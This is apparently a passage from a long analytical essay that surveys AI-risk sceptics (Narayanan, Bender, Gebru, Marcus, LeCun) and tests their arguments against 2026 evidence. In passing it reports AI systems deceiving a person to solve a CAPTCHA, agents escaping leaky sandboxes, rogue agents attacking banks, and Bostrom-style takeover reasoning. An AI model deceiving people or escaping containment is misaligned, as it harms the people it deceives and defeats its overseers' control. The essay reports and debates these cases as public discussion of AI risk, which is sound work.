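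Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, was more measured. He finds strong new evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but treats the claim that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence as separate. That acceleration requires better AI to produce more research labour, the extra labour to produce more effective research, and the research to produce better AI, with each round at least as strong as the last. The doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel out any gain from more labour, but such a shortage could still start to limit progress later.

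Narayanan had given his own reasons for doubt in September 2026, before METR published, in response to an Anthropic chart of how much of its research its models could do. He pointed to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers and release new software only moderately faster. He expects research to go the same way, because people will keep doing the work between the tasks, such as deciding what is worth doing, which is hard to put into instructions. He also worries that researchers who all use the same few models will end up with similar ideas.

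His distrust of benchmarks has some support. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. Two months earlier, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam had estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, though that estimate predates METR's figures.

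METR's findings are consistent with the gradual automation that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, since people still run the research. They fit less well with the many "speed limits" that the two expected to slow progress, because METR expected no significant bottleneck over the coming year, though with little confidence. Narayanan thinks people stay in control as long as they can check the process at enough points, but he accepts that they could lose control if AI systems designed their successors with no people involved. He considers such a closed loop a better target for regulation than model size.

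The doubling is a more immediate problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, even if takeoff never comes. They are calm about AI progress largely because of the delay between invention and use, and that delay is short inside an AI company. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, so the company was using them before any customer or outside regulator could reject them.

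Narayanan and Kapoor told Thompson that attackers don't face much of a delay either. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that "we don't have to fret as much about the speed of capability development". That may be right about jobs, but if open models stay a few months behind the best ones, and the best ones now improve twice as fast, hospitals and power grids have less time to prepare for each new kind of attack.

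## Stochastic parrots: Bender, Gebru and their co-authors

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru hold companies responsible for what AI does to people, but they think far less of the technology and have little patience with anyone who fears it will cause human extinction. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper she had written with Bender and two others. She says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned. The paper was published in March 2021 and gave critics of chatbots their best-known phrase, "stochastic parrots".

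### Form without meaning

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, rely on an old idea from linguistics, that a language consists of signs, each pairing a form with a meaning. The word "dog" has a form, its spelling and sound, and refers to a kind of animal. A language model's training text contains only forms. A model can learn that "dog" often appears near "bark", but it has no contact with dogs, and nobody tries to tell it anything. Bender and her co-authors conclude that it learns how forms combine but nothing about what they mean. Bender (2024) later restated the principle that a model can't learn what its training data leave out.

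Bender and her co-authors then explain why the output seems meaningful anyway. Readers automatically guess at a writer's beliefs and intentions, even when the writer is a stranger. When two other researchers asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, about a Russian mercenary group, it produced a fluent biography of the group's commander, with dates and postings. The text had no knowledgeable author, though a reader naturally imagines one. Bender and her co-authors say the coherence is in the eye of the beholder. They describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely each combination is, and they call such a system a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance).

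The argument doesn't establish that a model trained only on forms has no picture of the world, because text carries a lot of information about it. A network that predicts the next move in written records of chess games would do better if it kept track of where the pieces stood, even though the records contain only letters and numbers. So the argument shows that nobody gave the model meanings directly, but not how much the model could work out.

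Bender and colleagues also write that language models succeed only at tasks that can be "approached by manipulating linguistic form". In 2021 that sounded like a narrow range of tasks, but it now includes a good deal of programming. The claim is hard to refute, because whenever a model masters a new task, someone can say that the task doesn't need understanding. For the same reason, the claim doesn't limit what a model can do, and most of the danger depends on what it can do.

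### Which harms depend on the claim

Some of the harms in the paper would exist even if language models understood every word. Environmental damage is the clearest example, since data centres use electricity either way. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. That procedure was an extreme case because it included an automated search for the best model design. Training BERT, a widely used Google model, took about as much energy as a flight across America.

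Bender, Gebru and their co-authors' complaint is mostly about fairness. They ask why people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, should bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody builds comparable ones for their language, Dhivehi. They also warn that running a model could eventually use far more energy than training it, which matters more now that so many people use chatbots every day.

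Bias comes mainly from the training text. Companies gather that text from the web, where some people write far more than others. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can make the imbalance worse. The makers of one large collection threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex, which probably removed a lot of writing by gay and transgender people.

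A system that understood language could pick up the same prejudices, as children do from their parents. But if Bender and Gebru are right about meaning, a model can't recognize that a sentence is cruel and decide not to produce it, so people have to choose the training data carefully beforehand. Bias can also do harm when nobody reads the model's output, for example when a company uses a model to sort job applications and the rejected applicants may never learn that a model was involved.

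The claim about meaning matters most when people mistake synthetic text for communication. If an engineer writes that a bridge is safe, readers can ask how she knows and blame her if it falls down. Nobody is accountable for a chatbot's sentence in the same way. Bender and colleagues give the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned the "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them" in Hebrew. They add that longer passages of fluent text could lack the clues that would make a reader suspicious. This harm might therefore get worse as models improve, because people are less likely to check a system that is wrong once in a thousand answers than one that is wrong half the time.

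A person with a motive can misuse any fluent language model. Bender and colleagues describe how extremists could use one to fill a recruitment forum with invented members, so that a newcomer feels surrounded by like-minded people. They expect the worst harm to fall on the victims of any violence that follows. This risk would remain if models understood conspiracy theories, because they would write the posts at least as well.

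They worried less about people who ask a model for dangerous information. Their example was tax avoidance, and they assumed that users would know the answers weren't credible and would treat them as clues for a better web search. The parrot claim does limit this risk, because a model that only recombines sentences can't do much more for a would-be poisoner than a search engine can. But the limit disappears if the model can coach someone through practical problems, whether or not we think it understands what it says.

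### How extreme the "extreme harms" are

At the end of the paper, Bender and colleagues write that "applications that aim to believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms". They call work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development", and want researchers to understand its effects well enough to prevent foreseeable harm to society. The substantial harms they list just before the warning are stereotyping, denigration, growth in extremist ideology and wrongful arrest, but they don't describe an extreme harm.

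Of these, only extremist violence could plausibly kill more than 50 people in one incident, the figure in California's law. Even that would probably fall outside the legal definition, because the conduct the law lists doesn't include writing propaganda. None of these harms threatens human survival. In 2021, Bender and Gebru accepted that language models could severely harm large numbers of people, but they didn't claim that the models could cause a catastrophe by either standard. "Extreme" seems to refer to how badly some groups could suffer.

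Bender has since gone further, at least in passing. In an early 2026 episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the podcast she presents with the sociologist Alex Hanna, they and their guests discussed the expiry of the last treaty limiting nuclear weapons. Bender mocked the idea of putting "random text generators into crucial systems across the military" and said everybody else could only hope that the people closest to the launch systems knew better. Naomi Klein, one of the guests, answered that the world needs a new kind of disarmament movement.

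This was a sarcastic remark in a conversation, and Bender didn't explain how a chatbot's mistake would lead to a launch. But the route to mass death she described follows from her view of language models, because it depends on an officer trusting text that nobody meant. A nuclear strike would far exceed California's threshold, though the law's exemption for lawful federal activity might still exclude it.

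### The reply to the "pause" letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The letter cited the stochastic parrots paper in support, which annoyed the people who wrote it. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes one of them, Margaret Mitchell (not the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell): "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

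The four co-authors replied together in a statement that DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute, published on 31 March. Gebru had founded the institute after leaving Google. They agreed with parts of the letter, such as its call for watermarks that identify synthetic media. They objected to its talk of "powerful digital minds", which they regarded as imaginary, and said it ignored three harms that were already happening:

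- companies exploit workers and take data on a huge scale to make products that profit a few people;
- synthetic media are spreading, reproducing oppression and endangering the "information ecosystem";
- power is gathering in a few hands, which makes social inequality worse.

Bender listed similar risks in her own comments on the letter. She said the risks were about people concentrating power, about reproducing systems of oppression, and about damage to the information ecosystem and the natural ecosystem, and had never been about AI being too powerful.

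The two sides also wanted different remedies. A six-month pause on bigger models would not help the workers already traumatised by reading and filtering violent output from existing ones. DAIR's statement instead calls for laws that make companies disclose their training data, label synthetic media and take responsibility for what their products produce. It also calls for the people most affected, such as gig workers, immigrants and artists, to have a say.

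Some of the harms on Bender's list could become catastrophic, meaning that they could do damage on a national or global scale. Climate change already does such damage, though data centres are only one cause of it, and concentrated power could end in dictatorship. Bender and her co-authors don't go that far. They say concentrated power worsens inequality, and they treat "catastrophic" as their opponents' word. The letter had given eugenics as an example of something "potentially catastrophic", and in a footnote to the statement they pointed out that eugenics has been harming real people since the nineteenth century. They seem to think the word draws attention to imagined victims and away from actual ones.

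### Gebru and Torres on the ideas behind AGI

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published an account of why people want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. They traced the ambition to what Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* calls "seven interlocking ideologies", and named the bundle TESCREAL after the ideologies' initials. It includes transhumanism, which hopes to enhance people with technology, effective altruism, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Many of the same people appear under several headings. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the speakers use Nick Bostrom as an example and say they needed an acronym because listing every such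 connection would have been unmanageable. Gebru adds that she was mainly interested in how eugenics influenced both why people want AGI and what they imagine it will do.

A history like this can help explain who pays for AI research and whose idea of a good future guides it, but it can't settle whether AGI is dangerous. Similarly, knowing that chemistry grew partly out of alchemy doesn't help us predict whether a particular reaction will explode. Many people could also fear an AI takeover without accepting any of the seven ideologies.

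Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on the history. Engineers test a product against a defined use, but a system that is supposed to do everything has no defined use, so nobody can show that it is safe. They conclude that researchers should build systems for specific tasks instead. Someone who worries about misalignment could agree with all of this. This argument is probably the closest Gebru comes to the people she criticises, since she too thinks that trying to build AGI is unsafe.

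### "The AI Con" and the charge that doom talk sells AI

Bender and Hanna wrote *The AI Con* (2025) for general readers. Hanna worked for Gebru at Google, resigned after Gebru's departure, and is now director of research at DAIR. El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) summarises the book's case: AI isn't intelligent, makes more mistakes than its sellers admit, depends on thousands of remote workers, and gives no reason to expect an apocalypse. Bender and Hanna call AI a con that enriches certain people. *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract from the book, traces the hype back to the field's beginnings. John McCarthy, who is usually credited with the name "artificial intelligence", needed a label for a 1956 workshop and wanted one that would exclude Norbert Wiener, the pioneer of the neighbouring field of cybernetics.

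Bender and Hanna divide believers in AI into "boosters", who promise that it will solve our problems, and "doomers", who warn that it will kill us. According to a review in Eye magazine, they think the doomers add to the hype by exaggerating the industry's importance, while ignoring the harm it already does. In a November 2026 interview with El Español, *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender agreed that the apocalyptic warnings were an economic strategy. In her view, both camps tell the same story, in which an all-powerful machine is inevitable and nearly here, so customers naturally conclude that they should buy it as soon as possible.

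Other critics see the apocalyptic story about AI as a bid for power as well as sales. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that technology leaders present a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. Introducing an interview with Gebru, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, the journalist Gil Duran (2026) goes further and asks whether the story is a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources.

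There is some evidence for the charge. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both signed the 2023 extinction statement, as Goudarzi (2023) reports, and went on building the technology they had warned about. Fear of AI hasn't deterred investors either. Anthropic made its stock-market debut in November 2026, and KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026) reported Bender's criticism alongside the news.

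But some of the loudest warnings come from people who gave up their jobs to make them, such as Coxon and Geoffrey Hinton, and someone who resigns in alarm is unlikely to be promoting the company they left. The warnings have also led to demands that would badly hurt the companies' business, a poor result if they were marketing. After Meta's chief AI officer warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of superintelligence, the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

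An executive can be sincere and still profit from sounding alarmed, and the motive doesn't tell us whether the warning is true. A firm that sells burglar alarms has a reason to exaggerate burglary, but we can check the crime figures. Nobody has comparable figures for AI catastrophe, so people rely more on the speaker's judgement, and a financial interest is a fair reason to trust that judgement less. The charge therefore weakens appeals to the authority of industry insiders, but not arguments from evidence that outsiders can check.

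### Language and blame in 2026

Much of Bender's recent work is about the words people use for AI. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object to saying that a system "reasons", "hallucinates" or even "makes mistakes". They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 called such terms "wishful mnemonics". McDermott wrote that a programmer who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he ought to prove, and should instead call it "G0034" and see whether anyone is still convinced.

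Bender and Inie call human-like descriptions of AI "misleading at best, deadly at worst" because they lead people to trust the product too much and let its makers escape blame for what it does. Companies encourage these descriptions through design. Bender pointed out to El Español that chatbots refer to themselves as "I" and that some show the dots a messaging app displays while a friend is typing. She and Gebru had warned about such believable imitations of people in 2021.

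In September 2026 Gebru and Bender applied the argument to a summer of AI news in an article for MIT Technology Review. Bianet published a Turkish translation, *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026). Gebru and Bender argue that phrases such as "superintelligence" and "rogue models" shift responsibility from the companies to their products, which advertises the products as superhuman and helps the companies avoid answering for their actions. They attribute the summer's hacking incidents to poor security and think some celebrated mathematical results were less original than they looked.

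Gebru and Bender are right that a company remains responsible for software it failed to contain. If a zookeeper leaves a cage open, we blame the zookeeper, but we also want to know what the animal can do, and that doesn't depend on whose fault it was. Someone could likewise blame OpenAI entirely for its escaped agents and still be frightened by them.

Their other main proposal concerns regulators' priorities. "We need our regulators paying attention to the real harms," Bender told KIRO 7 in November, naming the environment, labour, education and healthcare.

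### Whether extinction distracts from present harm

Bender had made this argument at length three years earlier in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023), which contrasts science that investigates real harms with "glorified press releases about existential risks". She reasons that the public, the press and lawmakers have limited attention, and that extinction is dramatic enough to take up a lot of it. Bias, exploitation and pollution then get less attention, and the companies responsible escape regulation. Gebru has made the same complaint, and in *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, she discussed how AI companies had shaped the rules meant to govern them.

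The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which describes three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked how much the participants worried about different risks.

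Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses. If talk of extinction distracted people from present harms, their worry about those harms should have fallen. Participants were also more concerned about present harms than existential ones.

Experiments of this size could have missed a slight drop in concern, but not a large one. For example, a comparison between two groups of 1,000 people will usually detect a shift of about an eighth of a standard deviation, which psychologists would call small. The study is therefore good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines displace readers' other worries.

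Hoes and Gilardi's study is much weaker evidence about newspapers and governments. Reading a few headlines isn't like living through three years of them. More importantly, a participant can say on a questionnaire that she is very concerned about ten different things, but an editor has one front page, a legislature has a limited number of days, and a foundation can't give the same grant money to two researchers. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study these institutions, where attention is scarcest. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

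*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have created a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

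California's law, with its narrow focus on catastrophic risk, looks like an example of that gap. Ansari similarly said that reining in the leading AI labs must be "our top priority in Congress". But these examples show only what politicians put first. Talk of catastrophe distracted the legislature only if it would otherwise have passed something on bias or labour, and it might just as easily have spent the time on water or housing. A fair test would count the hearings, bills and grants devoted to each kind of harm before and after the extinction warnings of 2023, and compare places where the warnings got heavy coverage with places where they got little.

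The worries may also help each other, and the essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that they usually do. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, a left-wing magazine that might have sided with Bender, takes the summer's hacking incidents as a reason to "regulate aggressively". Regulators with the staff and legal powers to inspect an AI company for one danger can inspect it for others. Some of what Bender, Gebru and their co-authors asked for in 2023, especially disclosure, would also be useful to people who fear extinction.

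Campaigners may have their own reasons to talk about the harms on Bender's list. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, argue that messages about extinction haven't mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. The group has an interest in finding messages that work, so this isn't neutral evidence, but it is consistent with what Hoes and Gilardi found about people's priorities. If they are right, extinction talk is a poor way to capture public attention, and Bender has less reason to worry about its effect on the public than on legislators and donors.

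Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, makes a moral version of the argument that no survey could refute. In an interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that low-paid workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate disaster are already at risk. She argues that waiting for a threat that also endangers the most privileged person in the world implies that people already at risk don't matter until then. This is a good reason to deal with present harms now, but not a reason to ignore extinction, which would also kill the people she is defending.

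## Sceptics of deep learning: Marcus, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell

Bender, Gebru and their co-authors doubt that a system trained only on text can understand anything. Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell make a narrower criticism. They accept that machines might one day match human intelligence, but doubt that language models will do so without a very different design. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, criticised deep learning (training large neural networks on data) long before ChatGPT. LeCun helped to invent deep learning and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Mitchell, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, studies how people and machines form concepts.

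Marcus, LeCun and Mitchell disagree much more about AI's dangers than about the technology. Marcus thinks AI could help kill a great many people. LeCun has no concerns about human extinction (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*) but worries that a few companies will control what people read and believe. Mitchell mainly fears that people will trust machines that understand less than they seem to.

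### Marcus on mediocre AI

In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, a post from March 2023, Marcus complained that people confuse the danger of AI with the danger of superintelligence. He agreed with LeCun that language models are an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, and he didn't expect machines to improve themselves rapidly any time soon. He worried about "Mediocre AI", systems that are unreliable but widely deployed, both in how many people use them and in how much of the world the software can reach. The company Adept, for example, had just raised $350 million to let language models operate more or less any software.

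Marcus distinguished intelligence from power. He pointed out that one fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world, because the codes matter more than the fool's intelligence. OpenAI had recently reported that GPT-4 tricked a person into solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep automated programs out. Marcus thought a criminal could do a lot of damage with a system like that, however little it understood.

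Marcus took some of his examples from a Europol report, which said that language models would make phishing and fraud faster and more convincing, and could help terrorists gather information on topics such as financing. He went further, suggesting that terrorism helped by language models, perhaps combined with AI-written propaganda, could lead to nuclear war or to the deliberate release of pathogens worse than covid-19. He wrote that "many, many people could die," though perhaps not everyone.

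Marcus is combining an argument about accidents with an argument about misuse, and unreliability affects them in different ways.

The harm from accidents depends on how often people use a system, how often it fails, and how much damage each failure does. Suppose hospitals use a model for a million drug orders a year and it makes a serious mistake in one order out of a thousand, or 1,000 in total. If a better model fails half as often, but hospitals use it for five million orders, it makes 2,500 mistakes. So a more reliable system can cause more accidents, as long as its use grows faster than its failure rate falls. But doctors make mistakes too, and if they would have made 5,000 in the same five million orders, the hospitals were right to switch. Marcus therefore also needs to show that companies deploy AI where it does worse than people, or that its mistakes are harder to catch. Both claims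 are plausible, but they need evidence case by case.

Misuse is different because criminals can often tolerate failure. Someone who sends 10,000 phishing emails doesn't mind if 9,900 of them are clumsy. This helps to explain how Marcus can think AI is both a disappointing product and a dangerous one, since honest users usually need reliability more than criminals do. But attacks with many steps require more reliability. If making a biological weapon took twenty steps, and a novice relying on a chatbot got each one right 90 per cent of the time, the whole attempt would succeed about 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it would succeed about 82 per cent of the time. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but the worst kind of misuse clearly becomes easier as models become more reliable. Marcus's low opinion of the technology should therefore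 make him a little less worried about such attacks.

### The Senate, the letter and the book

Marcus signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors criticised. In May 2023 he testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI. He described a "perfect storm" of corporate irresponsibility, widespread deployment, a lack of regulation and inherent unreliability. He asked senators for a safety review, like the one for new drugs, before companies release AI widely, and for an agency that could monitor products after release and recall them.

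Two weeks later he declined to sign the one-sentence statement on extinction, as CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports. In an interview quoted in the Taipei Times (2023), he said he wasn't very concerned about extinction "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete". He was more worried that people were building systems they couldn't control well, which he thought posed many risks that were "maybe not literally existential".

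Marcus's 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley* lists twelve immediate dangers of generative AI, including political disinformation, market manipulation, defamation, fake pornography, discrimination and overreliance on unreliable systems. Cyberattacks and biological weapons, which share one entry, are the most likely source of mass death. The other dangers mostly do damage gradually. He argues in the book that we are "not on the best path right now, either technically or morally". Hoffmann quotes this line in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview in which Marcus also says that language models have reached a point of diminishing returns.

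Marcus worries that progress may not stall as he expects. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, a reply to a journalist who had accused AI sceptics of offering false comfort, he says he would bet a lot on diminishing returns but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He thinks even a 5 per cent chance that he is wrong is reason enough to prepare now. He adds that a slowdown wouldn't last forever and that a global treaty takes a long time to negotiate. His policy advice is therefore about the same whether or not his forecast is right.

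### His odds of extinction

Marcus has given few numbers. The first was a 1 per cent risk, which he tweeted about shortly before his March 2023 post, but in the post he explained that it "was just a thought experiment". Asked how likely his scenarios were, including those short of extinction, he answered that "we have no earthly idea", except that the chance was not zero.

By May 2025 he was more definite. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus recalls telling the podcast Doom Debates that month that his p(doom), or estimate of the chance of extinction, was low. He thought catastrophe was likely but extinction "vanishingly unlikely", because people are genetically diverse, resourceful and spread across the planet. He also thought AI was unlikely to act out of malice soon, and that somebody could eventually stop an attack with homemade biological weapons, even if it did a lot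 of damage first.

In July 2025 Marcus raised his estimate to "maybe 3%", because of Elon Musk and not because the technology had impressed him more. Musk's company xAI had just released Grok 4. Musk said at the launch that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it. Meanwhile Grok was producing antisemitic and sexually violent text, and the company blamed an earlier episode on a few small changes to the system. Marcus concluded that xAI was controlling its model by trial and error. On the morning he was writing, the Washington Post reported that the Defense Department had begun using Grok.

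Marcus listed conditions that might let one person do enormous harm, including worldwide business interests, influence over governments and information, military contracts, an AI system with a lot of power but not necessarily much intelligence, and recklessness about risk. He thought Musk met them. Musk also wanted to build billions of robots, although Marcus put the chance of a billion this decade near zero.

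This is the argument from unreliability again, with a powerful owner added. It makes a large accident or a military disaster easier to imagine, but it is less clear why it should raise the odds of extinction. Marcus had said that extinction was vanishingly unlikely because people are diverse and widely scattered, and he repeated those reasons in the same post as grounds for hope. They would still hold if a fleet of robots went out of control. By the end he was describing "significant harm to the world", which is far less severe than extinction. The 3 per cent probably reflects how alarmed he was that July.

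He hasn't estimated the probability of a lesser catastrophe in these posts, although he thinks one is much more likely than extinction and many of his policies are meant to prevent one. That estimate would have been more useful than one for extinction, because people can imagine the events involved and compare them with past wars, pandemics and industrial accidents.

### Marcus in 2026

On 10 September 2026, Marcus (2026) published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* in reply to the television presenter's interview with the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. He defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted that people inside the AI companies sincerely hold such fears, but doubted that they know much about how the world works outside their technical field.

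Marcus gave several reasons for rejecting predictions of human extinction by 2030. He doesn't think machines are trying to take over, now or soon. He also doesn't think they are superintelligent yet, though he expects they eventually will be. His main argument is that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to kill everyone, someone would still have to explain how it would succeed, and he says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He thinks people who predict extinction are imagining a war between humans and machines without knowing how wars work.

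The first two reasons depend on his view of the technology, but the third doesn't. It has some force, since killing every person on Earth is much harder than winning a war. But a weak chess player can't predict which moves a grandmaster will use to beat him, and that is no reason to expect a draw. Marcus can answer that chess has fixed rules under which the stronger player usually wins, while nobody knows whether intelligence can bring about extinction at all. That leaves more uncertainty than a flat "you don't need to worry" suggests, at least for dates after 2030. His point also doesn't cover futures in which machines or their owners take power and leave people alive. And his own 3 per cent estimate from the year before lacked the explanation he now asks of Coxon.

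In the same post he blames "Doomer" talk for making the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He says investors put in billions more every time somebody predicts the end of the world, and calls the resulting concentration of power highly dangerous in itself. He cites the pause letter, which he himself signed, as an example of the Doomers' talent for publicity. In 2023 he had written that criticising people for focusing on the "wrong risks" helped nobody, because there was "enough risk to go around".

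His new complaint is compatible with that older remark if the warnings do harm beyond using up attention. The complaint is about investors, so the survey experiments on whether extinction headlines distract the public can't settle it. But Marcus offers little evidence that fear brought in the money. Investors could also see millions of people and many large companies paying for chatbots, and they might well have invested anyway.

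In May, Marcus had written about the speed of progress in a post called "Misplaced panic over AI progress". METR had just published a graph of the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. According to ClawdBytes (2026), the graph put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours, and some forecasters worried that the model had broken the measuring tool. PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, a summary written by a language model, lists his objections. METR counts a task length as achieved if the model succeeds half the time, which is a low bar. Some of the improvement may come from attaching symbolic tools, such as programs that execute code and check the result, rather than from bigger models. And software tasks are a narrow sample of what people do.

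These are fair objections to anyone who says that AGI has arrived. Marcus makes a similar argument in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* against researchers who treat benchmark scores as proof of general intelligence. The objections are weaker as reasons not to panic, because an attacker who succeeds half the time can try again, and a break-in does the same damage whether the program's skill came from scale or from a symbolic tool. Marcus has argued for years that neural networks need such tools. If he is right about where the gains come from, the industry has started taking his technical advice, and the systems have become more dangerous partly as a result.

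By the autumn Marcus was more worried about present harm than the word "misplaced" might suggest. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that he warned on the Fox Business network that AI will cost lives, and said that self-regulation and the White House's safety framework were not enough. On 22 October his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, carried a post about AI agents attacking American banks, with a question in the subtitle about what piece of infrastructure might be next. In the same weeks he wrote about the lack of measurable financial returns from AI, and on 5 November he wrote that the bubble might finally have popped.

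Those two themes are more compatible than they seem, because a model can be too unreliable to replace an accountant yet good enough to rob a bank's customers. The 2026 gains weaken Marcus's position somewhat, since "mediocre" no longer describes a system that can finish many 16-hour programming tasks. But they change the risks he worries about more than they reduce them, since ordinary accidents may become rarer for each use and skilled attacks become more likely.

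### LeCun and machines with objectives

LeCun shares Marcus's low opinion of language models but finds it far more reassuring. On 16 September 2026 he spoke at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, a few days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026, translated), LeCun said that language models are very limited and "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence. He also accused the people who warn of extinction of wrapping themselves in ethics and of having an enormous superiority complex. Two weeks later, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun had called Amodei deluded in remarks to Fortune magazine and had blamed the year's rogue-agent incidents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments where companies test software.

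The core of LeCun's technical case against language models is a mathematical argument he has given in many lectures. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of introducing an error the model can't recover from, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. If *e* is one in a thousand, a model would complete a 10,000-token task correctly about once in 22,000 attempts. He concluded that such models can't be made controllable.

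The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't go back and fix them. But current systems run their code, read the error message and try again. If the formula described them accurately, they would almost never finish a task that takes a programmer a whole day, and METR's results show that they often do. The argument therefore doesn't show that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, though LeCun may still be right about that.

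LeCun isn't sceptical of all AI. His company, AMI Labs, is working on an alternative called the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A JEPA model learns to predict an abstract description of what comes next instead of the exact next word or pixel. Someone watching a car approach a junction can predict that it will turn without predicting how every leaf on the trees will move, and LeCun wants machines to learn about the physical world in the same way.

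LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a machine that would use its model of the world to predict the results of several possible actions, give each result a cost, and choose the actions with the lowest total cost. Designers would fix some of the costs permanently so that the machine couldn't change them. A kitchen robot, for instance, might get a heavy penalty for moving fast while holding a knife near a person. LeCun calls this approach objective-driven AI.

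A system like that has goals in a fairly literal sense, and it pursues them through plans. So LeCun denies only that current language models have goals, and he is trying to build machines that do. If he succeeds, there will be something that resembles the planning machine in Bostrom's story, and deflationists usually answer the argument about takeover by saying that nothing does.

He therefore needs a reason to think that goal-driven machines will be safe, and he gives two. One is that the desire to dominate others evolved in social animals and doesn't come with intelligence. He made this case with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in a 2019 article for Scientific American, and he often points out that orangutans are clever but, being mostly solitary, have little urge to dominate. This is a good reply to people who picture a power-hungry robot, but not to the instrumental convergence thesis,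 which doesn't assume any urge to dominate.

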